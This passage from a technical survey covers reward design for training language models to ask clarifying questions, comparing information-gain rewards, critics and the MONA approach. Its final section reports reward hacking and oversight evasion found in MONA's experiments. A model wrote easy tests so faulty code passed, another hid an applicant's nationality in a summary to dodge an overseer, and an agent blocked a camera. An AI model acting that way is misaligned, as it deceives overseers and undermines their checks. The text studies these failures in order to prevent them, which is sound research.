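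Li and colleagues tested the alternative by replacing the frozen model with the one being trained. F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked on only 23% of ambiguous requests. That is worse than leaving out the information reward. They argue that the reward drifts when the model being trained also does the scoring. The successes of IGPO and of Auzina and colleagues show that this doesn't always happen, but a frozen model is probably safer when the trained model's belief tracking is in doubt.

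InfoPO's reward has a different weakness, because a reply can change the next message without helping with the task. If the patient mentions a new dog, the model may well ask about the dog. Kong and colleagues therefore combine the reward with the final result. When they left out the final result, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.455 to 0.312, and a 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than before training.

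They also prove that some information is necessary. For instance, a model must gain at least 3 bits in total to identify one of eight equally likely intentions without error. But information alone doesn't guarantee a right answer. *CIGPO* (2026), which rewards information gain in models that read evidence over several turns, reports an average total gain of 4.06 in attempts that ended correctly and 2.10 in valid attempts that were completely wrong. *CIGPO* notes that this gap may partly reflect easier questions.

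### Why the sum matters

Rewards for progress can change which behaviour is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that to avoid this, the extra reward must be the difference in a potential, which is a number attached to each state. For a conversation, the potential Φ could be the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Each turn then earns the value of Φ after the turn minus its value before.

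Over T turns, these rewards add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

The intermediate values cancel. Φ₀ describes the start of the conversation, so it is the same whatever the model asks, but Φ_T depends on the questions and has to be removed. The usual way is to set the potential to 0 once the conversation is over, so that the last step's extra reward is 0 − Φ_T. The extra rewards then always total −Φ₀, and whichever way of asking was best under the outcome reward remains the best. If rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per turn, each difference becomes γΦ_t − Φ_{t−1}, and the same argument works.

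Deducting the potential at the end removes the incentive to keep asking questions that won't change the decision. In the earlier example, seven of eight illnesses need only rest, so a doctor can stop once she has ruled out the eighth. Without the deduction, a doctor who is also rewarded for her final belief in the right illness would gain another 2.81 bits on average by identifying which of the seven it is, even though the treatment is the same. None of the methods described here makes this deduction. The omission probably matters less when the task is to name the answer, since a model that gives the right answer a high probability will usually name it.

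The guarantee also requires a learner that maximises the whole sum. In the two-clue case, the doctor can ask about findings X and Y, which identify the disease only together, or ask question C, which is right 70% of the time. The average rewards in bits are:

| Plan | First question | Second question | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, then X | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

If the credit for a question includes the rewards of later turns, X gets 1 and C gets 0.12, so the doctor learns to ask X first. If the credit includes only the question's own reward, X gets 0 and C scores higher, even though the rewards themselves haven't changed.

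IGPO follows the first rule, crediting each turn with the sum of its own score and all later ones, without discounting. Before adding the rewards up, it subtracts the group's average reward from each one, which penalizes each extra turn when the average is positive. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold exactly, but a question like X can still receive credit for what it makes possible. In tests on seven sets of search questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9 out of 100 with the outcome reward alone, 52.8 with the information reward alone and 58.7 with both.

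In the other methods, the information reward for a question counts only what that question reveals, but most of them also give the question a share of the reward for the final result. In Auzina and colleagues' method, the belief reward has a weight of 0.1. If the right diagnosis is worth 1 and there are no penalties, X earns 1 as long as the model then asks Y. C earns 0.7 from the diagnosis and only about 0.02 from the change in belief, so the final result outweighs the myopic reward. CIGAsk puts the two rewards on the same scale and weights them equally, so it could favour C more strongly.

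ECHO has the least protection because it credits a question only with the rewards from its own turn. Whether this matters depends on the list of candidates. If the list contains only the two diseases, asking about X eliminates nothing. If it contains all four combinations of X and Y, asking about X eliminates half of them and earns a reward of 0.5.

### Replies that lower belief in the truth

The fall in entropy penalises the question about ACE inhibitors whenever the patient takes one. For the same 200 men with a cough, the probability of the true cause gives a more sensible result:

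| Men | Number | Probability of the true cause | Gain (nats) | With CIGAsk's limits | Without negative gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug, which is the cause | 20 | 10% → 67% | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Take the drug, other cause | 10 | 90% → 33% | −0.99 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Don't take the drug | 170 | 90% → 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average | 200 | | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The question now gets its highest reward when it shows that the drug is the cause, but it still gets a negative reward in the ten consultations where the drug is not the cause. Clipping, which limits large losses, reduces this penalty. Li and colleagues limit gains to between −0.5 and 2 nats, and Auzina and colleagues replace every negative gain with zero. When Auzina and colleagues left negative values in, training went worse because a few large ones could outweigh the final result.

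But clipping also stops the differences from cancelling. Suppose one reply halves the probability of the right answer and the next restores it. The two changes are −1 and +1 bit, which sum to zero. With the negative change clipped to zero, the pair earns 1 bit, so a model could in principle gain reward by lowering the probability and then restoring it. In a well-known failure of this type, a simulated cyclist received rewards for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues trace such failures to rewards that are not differences in a potential.

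Clipping also favours unreliable questions. In the two-clue case, question C gains 0.49 bits when its answer is right and loses 0.74 when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.12. Counting the losses as zero raises the average to 0.34.

Auzina and colleagues' model avoided this problem. The number of questions it asked per game and its rate of repetition both fell during training, faster than with the outcome reward alone. The low weight on the belief reward and the penalties for extra turns and repetition may explain this. Training collapsed when Auzina and colleagues raised the weight to 0.5 or more.

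### Needless questions

Even with an ideal potential, a model doesn't learn to save the user's time unless the original reward includes a penalty for asking questions. Without that penalty, a useless question doesn't affect the model's reward, because it leaves the potential unchanged. Developers have to set the penalty separately.

CIGAsk's penalty for asking about clear requests does this, with mixed results. The trained model asked questions on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous, so at those rates, roughly 60% of the conversations in which it asked would have needed no question. The information reward may have contributed to these unnecessary questions, since the version without it asked on only 16.7% of clear requests.

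A model can learn to ask when it matters without often questioning clear requests. The same training led a different model, Gemma-2-9B, to ask questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774. The Qwen model also asked less often on general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, doing so for roughly 6% to 9% of them.

Kong and colleagues try to prevent needless questions by varying the weight of the information reward. The weight is highest when all attempts at a task end with the same result, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from the results. Early in training, this happened in roughly 31–42% of groups of attempts on two of their benchmarks and 76–81% on the third. As the results begin to differ, the weight falls and the final result determines more of the reward. When this adjustment was removed, the model asked many more generic open questions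 and its conversations grew longer. Of the turns that earned the highest information rewards with the adjustment in place, 59% were targeted clarifications and 12% were generic questions.

How informative a question is also depends on how the simulated user answers. If asking for "more details" made the user reveal everything, that would be the most informative question. Li and colleagues instruct their simulated user to answer only the point the model asked about, in under 20 words, and to push back against vague questions. The model therefore learns to be specific partly because of these instructions. Answers from people who volunteer several facts at once would reward different habits.

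### Known answers and helpful users

Most of these rewards require the right answer during training. As with AReW's belief labels, this matters little when the outcome reward also uses the answer. But it seriously limits their use for open-ended requests, such as help with a difficult letter, where several answers might be equally good. Auzina and colleagues warn that rewarding belief in a single reference answer could make a model's responses less varied. Wang and colleagues leave tasks without known answers to future work.

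InfoPO's information reward doesn't require a right answer, but its training still needs a score for the final result. CIGAsk needs its labels for ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, but they haven't tested this. ECHO can compute the belief exactly in the number game, so it avoids language-model probabilities there, but Nath and colleagues acknowledge that a medical consultation would require an approximation.

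A wrong reply can turn the reward for a good question into a penalty. Li and colleagues trained their model with three different simulated users, each of which had the same information about what the user meant:

| Simulated user | F1 | Asked if ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 46.2% |

They then checked eight replies from each of the two Qwen models by hand. All eight of the larger model's replies matched the user's intention, but only one of the smaller model's did. In one case, the user meant the change from the first quarter to the second. When asked which period the user meant, the smaller model replied "Fiscal Year 2019". The question was right, but the reply contained nothing that pointed the frozen model to the correct answer.

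A developer can therefore use a fairly small open model as the simulated user, provided that it answers accurately. Changing the simulated user after training also did limited harm. Auzina and colleagues' model won 36% of its games with the simulated user it had trained with, and 31% and 38% with two much larger models. Kong and colleagues found slightly better average results when they improved the simulated user's instructions or used a stronger model as the user.

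These tests mostly replaced one cooperative user with another that was at least as capable. Patients may forget, misunderstand a question or hide something embarrassing. If the man with the cough can't remember whether he takes any tablets, the best question in the consultation gets almost no reward, and training that rewards a question only for the reply it gets gives the model little reason to rephrase it and try again.

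## Critics that judge a question by the rest of the conversation

A question may bring no useful information at first and still lead to the right answer if the model follows it up. To reward such a question, a critic has to take later turns into account. It can predict them as soon as the model asks, or score the question after the conversation ends. In both cases, the score depends on what the model does next.

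### When the model rarely follows up

In the two-clue case, findings X and Y identify the disease only together, while question C points to the right disease 70% of the time. Suppose the model asks about X first, then asks about Y with probability p and otherwise asks C. Its expected accuracy is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.3p

Starting with C gives an accuracy of 0.7 whatever the model asks next. X is therefore the better first question whenever p is above zero, but its advantage shrinks as p falls. The last column shows how many conversations are needed with each first question for the difference in accuracy to reach twice its standard error.

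| Chance that Y follows X | Accuracy after X | Accuracy after C | Conversations needed with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 70% | about 1,800 |
| 50% | 85% | 70% | about 60 |
| 90% | 97% | 70% | about 13 |

The model may still learn the pair by learning the second question first. Once it has asked about X, asking about Y beats asking C by 30 percentage points, however rarely the model asks about Y. About ten attempts at each are enough to detect this difference. As the model learns to ask about Y, p rises, and asking about X becomes detectably better too. But if the model starts with X in 10% of conversations and asks about Y in 10% of those, it needs about 1,000 conversations to try the pair ten times.

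### A graph of possible dialogues

Before training begins, DialogGRPO, which Zhang and colleagues developed alongside VagueBench, estimates what each question leads to. It builds a graph in which each point stands for the set of facts the user has revealed so far. At each point, an outside model proposes several questions and a simulated user answers them. A question that reveals something new leads to another point. Conversations that reveal the same facts in different orders reach the same point.

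Each question then gets a reward with two parts:

reward = lookahead value + α × number of new facts

The second part is the immediate reward, which is capped. The method computes the lookahead value by following several paths onward through the graph and averaging their scores. A path's score is a measure of how well the final answer would cover what the user wanted, minus a penalty λ for each turn. A question that reveals nothing gets the average lookahead value at its point in the graph, minus λ.

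One user in the benchmark writes only "Palo Alto Japanese food". He wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, with a private room and a price of around $120 per person. Asking about the occasion or the budget would reveal one fact either way, so the two questions have equal immediate rewards. But if the conversations that follow the occasion question score 0.7 on average and those that follow the budget question score 0.6, the occasion question gets the higher reward.

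DialogGRPO compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation. ECHO could only approximate this by comparing the same-numbered turns of different games. The model then imitates all the proposed questions but gives more weight to the better ones, using the weight exp(A/β), where A is the question's advantage and β is a setting. With β = 1, a question with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37.

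Zhang and colleagues tested what each part of the reward contributes. Coverage runs from 0 to 1. Each cell has two figures, the first for requests missing the goal and the second for requests missing both the goal and the details.

| Training | Coverage of the final answer | Facts obtained per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the highest-scoring paths | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
| Both parts of the reward | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.87 |
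| Without the lookahead value | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| Without the immediate reward | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.85 |

Without the lookahead value, the model collected facts almost as quickly but gave worse answers, slightly worse than after plain imitation. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can learn to ask informative questions without learning to ask the ones that most improve its final answer.

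The test doesn't isolate foresight completely, though, because the lookahead value is also the only part of the reward that measures the final answer or penalizes extra turns. Removing it therefore removes the developer's goal as well as information about later turns.

The lookahead value also reflects how the outside model would continue the conversation, because that model proposes all the questions in the graph. It can see which facts are missing, while the model in training can't. This could help in the two-clue case, because the outside model may follow X with Y more often than the model in training does. X would then get a high score before the model in training had learned to use it. But the score would be too high if that model never learned to ask about Y.

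The method saves computation because no simulated user has to answer during training. It also worked with a second base model, Gemma3-27B. But the tendency to ask transferred only partly to other requests. After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question on 16.3% of ambiguous search questions from another benchmark, up from 1.1% but far below the roughly 90% on VagueBench. Gemma's share rose from 1.1% to 34.4%.

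The simulated user always gave a clear answer when a question matched a missing fact. Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with people, who give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

### Simulated futures and learned values

CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates during training how the rest of the conversation will go. After each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward depends on how well the task turns out, how much text the user has to read and how engaging the conversation is. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%.

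Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that a model will ask questions in unfamiliar situations. Zhang and colleagues tested the released CollabLLM model on VagueBench and found that it asked questions in response to only 3.2% of requests that lacked a goal and 4.4% of those that lacked both a goal and details. DialogGRPO, applied to the same 8-billion-parameter base model, reached 76.6% and 82.0%. The comparison favours DialogGRPO because it had trained on requests of the same kind, while CollabLLM had trained on tasks such as editing documents and writing code.

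Simulating several futures for every reply takes a lot of computation. A developer can instead train a critic to predict the final result directly. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and influential method for doing this. Its critic estimates the value of a whole message. The critic learns from one turn at a time by moving its estimate towards the reward for that turn plus its own estimate of what will follow. The language model then learns to write messages that the critic scores highly.

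This design can reuse old conversations, which ordinary PPO discards after each update. In a version of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, PPO needed more than 100,000 games to reach a level that ArCHer reached in fewer than 1,000. ArCHer also did better than the other methods in Guess My City, where the model can ask open questions. These tests were small by today's standards and mostly used GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters.

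SWEET-RL trains its critic on pairs of conversations, one more successful than the other. The critic then ranks several possible messages at each turn, and the language model learns from the better and worse ones. On the collaborative programming and design tasks its developers built it for, SWEET-RL's success rate was about 6 percentage points higher than that of other multi-turn methods.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one critic to estimate values for both whole turns and individual tokens. The turn's value sets the overall credit for a message, and the token values divide that credit among its tokens. In the paper's tests, this combination did better than either kind of value alone, even when the critic used only two of the original model's 28 layers. The tasks involved household instructions, shopping, puzzles and science experiments, and the model had no user to question.

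Rare follow-ups remain a problem even with a learned critic. If the model asks about Y only 10% of the time after X, a perfect critic scores X at 0.73 and C at 0.70, so an error of a few hundredths can reverse their order.

### Predictions written in words

A score also doesn't show the model how to improve a message. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a critic that describes how the conversation is likely to continue and explains what is wrong with the proposed message.

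In one example, a customer-service model is about to change a customer's order, and the rules allow only one change per order. The critic predicts that the customer will ask for another change later and that the system will refuse it. Because of this prediction, the model first asks whether the customer wants to change anything else.

The critic learns to make these predictions in four steps:

1. The model sends a message and receives a reply.
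2. The critic describes how the conversation might continue from there.
3. It combines the actual reply with this description and comments on the original message.
4. The critic then learns to produce the same account from the message alone, before seeing the reply.

Information about later turns thus passes back one turn at a time, as in ArCHer, but in words. The model uses the critic's comment to revise its message, then learns to write the revised version without the comment. A single language model fills all these roles, using different prompts.

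Hong and colleagues compared this method with several others in Twenty Questions and in simulated customer service for an online shop. The figures are success rates for two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion.

| Training | Twenty Questions, 7B | Customer service, 7B | Twenty Questions, 32B | Customer service, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the final result | 17.2% | 31% | 24.0% | 52% |
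| GRPO with the final result | 18.4% | 32% | 25.6% | 49% |
| Comments based on extra attempts | 25.8% | 25% | 31.8% | 44% |
| Trained critic picks the best of several messages | 24.2% | 29% | 31.4% | 51% |
| Trained critic and revised messages | 26.0% | 42% | 32.1% | 56% |

In Twenty Questions, written feedback clearly worked better than the final result alone, but training the critic made almost no difference. An untrained model that read four extra attempts and summarised them did practically as well as the trained critic, though it needed about five times as many conversations per update.

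The trained critic helped more in customer service. Revising a message also worked better there than picking the best of several, probably because a revision can contain an idea that none of the original messages had. A revision added such an idea in a game of Twenty Questions where the hidden object was a raisin. The model had started to go through colours one by one. The critic suggested that taste and size would tell fruits apart better, and the revised message asked whether the object often appears in fruit salad.

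The critic's predictions were only moderately accurate. When Hong and colleagues converted its comments into estimated chances of success, the estimates explained 33% of the variation in results among customer-service conversations, compared with 18% for the untrained critic and 41% for a critic that produced only a number. A numerical critic can therefore predict results better, even though a written critique gives the model more information to use.

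Hong and colleagues also prove that their critic ranks messages correctly once it has fully learned. The proof assumes that combining two descriptions in words has the same effect as adding numerical features of the future. They acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to guarantee in practice.

In the two-clue case, a critic's comment can make the model more likely to ask the follow-up question. If the model is about to ask C after learning about X, the critic can point out that Y would settle the diagnosis. The model then revises its message to ask about Y, even if it would almost never have done so by itself. The critic still has to know or discover that X and Y together settle the diagnosis.

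### Looking back at a finished conversation

A critic that judges a question after the conversation ends can see whether the model followed up on it. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a critic to train models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. These models query a search engine instead of a person, but working out how much credit each query deserves is a similar problem.

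After each attempt, a frozen language model reads the whole transcript and the correct answer, then labels every search good or bad. A search is good if it contributes to the answer or returns partly useful information. It is bad if it repeats an earlier search, is unclear, goes in the wrong direction or returns misleading information.

The good searches share one point of credit equally, and the bad ones get none. The final advantage is

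0.25 × the search's share + 0.75 × the advantage of the whole attempt

If two of three searches are good and the attempt has an advantage of −1, each good search gets 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.625 and the bad one gets −0.75. If the attempt succeeds with an advantage of +1, each good search gets 0.875 and the bad one gets 0.75. A bad search in a successful attempt therefore still becomes more likely, but by less than a good one.

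With these labels, a 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 38.4% of questions exactly right across four tests, compared with 35.3% without them. Training was also more stable, whereas performance collapsed after about 400 steps when the model was trained on the final result alone.

A larger critic raised the average for a 3-billion-parameter model from 34.3% to 36.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, to 37.7%, because a loss on one of the four tests outweighed gains on the other three. Better labels probably help, but the results don't show it consistently.

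The researchers also compared the labels with those of human evaluators on 20 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched the human ones about 80% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as estimates based on ten simulated continuations of each search, and a 30-billion-parameter critic did better. Labelling every search with the final result gave the lowest agreement. Judging searches in hindsight can therefore take much less computation than simulating continuations and be just as accurate. The comparison may be somewhat biased towards hindsight, because people who can read the whole attempt are likely to judge that way too.

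### When hindsight rewards luck

A label given in hindsight can depend on information that wasn't available to the model when it asked the question. A critic that has been given the diagnosis may label a lucky opening guess about ramipril as good, or label a sensible question as bad because the reply happened to suggest the wrong disease.

Luck distorts the labels less over many conversations. If the model keeps opening with a guess about one particular drug, the guess will usually be wrong, and the bad labels will outnumber the good ones. But this holds only if the critic labels the wrong guesses bad, and it might label them good because they ruled something out.

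Hiding the right answer from the critic is one possible remedy. When CriticSearch tested this, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 38.4% to 36.6%, still above the result without any labels. Most of the drop came from a single test, so the effect of hiding the answer may be smaller than this.

Hindsight can also lead to the wrong choice in the two-clue case. If Y follows X, both questions contributed to the diagnosis and each gets half a point. If C follows X, a strict critic labels X bad because it made no difference. X therefore earns 0.5p on average. When C comes first and the next question adds nothing, C gets the whole point whenever its reply points to the right disease, for an average of 0.7.

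The labels therefore favour C even if the model always asks about Y after X. The final result favours X and has three times the weight, but its advantage depends on p. If half of the attempts start with each question, X is favoured overall only when the model follows it with Y more than about 28% of the time. A critic that recognised X would have been useful with Y could correct this, but it would be relying on knowledge of the two findings rather than on what happened in the conversation.

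### Scoring advice by what follows

A developer can test whether a critic's comments help instead of trusting its judgement. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) train a critic this way in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. They stop a model partway through a task and have the critic write 16 different comments. The model then continues from the same point with each comment in turn. A comment scores 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO-style training makes the critic more likely to write the successful comments, while the model that receives them stays unchanged.

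The main tasks required a model to combine two to four facts from different texts. When a 4-billion-parameter model searched a set of 20 passages, its success rate rose from 21.6% without a critic to 46.9% with a trained critic. The same critic without training raised it only to 23.3%.

A critic trained on a version that used Wikipedia searches also helped with customer service, which it had never practised:

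| Model receiving the advice | Task | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Online shop | 44.7% | 42.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Airline | 31.3% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Online shop | 50.3% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Airline | 74.4% | 74.4% | 78.1% |

The tests included only 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain. In these conversations the critic often advised the model to check the facts, ask the customer a question or carry out an action, whereas in web research it mostly recommended another search or a final answer.

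The most useful advice also depended on the model. In web research, the smaller model tended to stop too early and benefited most from suggestions for more searches. The larger model tended to keep going after it had the answer and benefited most from advice to stop. A critic that encouraged every model to ask more questions would therefore help some and slow others down.

The timing of a comment also mattered. In one test, moving a single comment from the third step to the fourth raised the smaller model's success rate from 18% to 31%. Polezhaev and colleagues usually let the model decide when to request advice, so they don't have to choose a step in advance.

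A score based on one continuation is noisy. If a comment leads to success 60% of the time, its score has a standard deviation of 0.49 with one continuation and 0.22 with five. But training with five continuations led to similar final performance, so Polezhaev and colleagues used one. Sixteen comments still require sixteen continuations from every starting point. The developer must also be able to restore that point exactly, so the method can't be used with real patients.

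Training the model directly worked slightly better than adding a critic to the untrained model (49.7% versus 46.9%). Combining the two worked better still. A new critic, trained with the improved model, raised that model's success rate to 63.6%, while the old critic raised it only to 51.7%. A critic's advice seems to work best when the critic has learned the weaknesses of the model it advises.

A critic trained on outcome-based scores can also learn to do the task itself. On mathematical problems, the critic began to supply complete solutions after a few hundred training steps, and the other model only had to copy them. This is harder for a medical critic because the patient's answers aren't available in advance. But when models can guess most diagnoses from the opening complaint, as they can in MediQ, the critic might learn to recommend the most likely diagnosis instead of a question.

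In the two-clue case, scored advice has the same advantage as the written predictions. The critic can recommend asking about X and then Y, and if the model follows this advice, the diagnosis is always right. The comment therefore scores 1 even if the model would rarely have asked both questions on its own. For training to work, the critic only has to suggest the pair occasionally.

### Foresight without rewards from later turns

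All these methods let later events raise or lower the score of an earlier message. A model can therefore learn useful combinations of messages, but also harmful ones. For example, rewarding a model when users accept its advice could teach it to ask questions that make them less careful, as the clarifying questions in Zheng and colleagues' study did.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, designed *MONA* to prevent this. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer judges each action by how useful it is likely to be later on, and the model learns to maximise only that immediate judgement. The two kinds of credit for turn t are

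ordinary reinforcement learning: r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

MONA: r_t + approval_t

where r is the reward for a turn and T is the last turn. Under MONA, the rewards of later turns never reach the earlier action. The safety argument is that a model then has no incentive to prepare a trick in one turn that pays off in another. If the overseer doesn't see why an early step is useful, that step earns no approval, even if it would lead to a high reward.

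Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its final reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that faulty programs could pass. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and this trick did not develop.
- A language model first summarised a loan application and then decided on it. The reward favoured decisions influenced by the applicant's nationality, but the overseer penalised open references to it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the information in the summary and use it in the decision. MONA prevented this.
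- In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and then push in more. MONA taught it the intended behaviour.

None of these tests involved asking a user questions, and in each one the researchers knew which trick to look for. The tests show that the principle can work, but not how well an overseer could judge questions in an open conversation.

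MONA also can't stop tricks that take only one turn. An overseer could still approve questions that merely sound good, as the judge in ALFA's tests sometimes did.

If a developer trained the overseer to predict whether users will accept the final advice, the overseer would learn to approve questions that make users less careful. This would bring back the incentive that MONA removes from the model's reward. The overseer's approval therefore has to reflect an independent view of what makes a good consultation, which limits how much the developer can use outcomes to improve that approval.

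This arrangement has an unexpected advantage in the two-clue case. An overseer who knows that X and Y belong together can judge X by what a competent doctor would do next. X then scores 1 and C scores 0.7, no matter how rarely the model asks about Y. In the next turn, the overseer approves Y for the same reason, so the model can learn both questions at once.

The drawback is that the model can't learn a strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise. For example, an overseer who doesn't know that two settings in a company's software interact has no reason to approve a question about the first one. A model trained on final results could discover the connection by trial and error, although it might need thousands of conversations.
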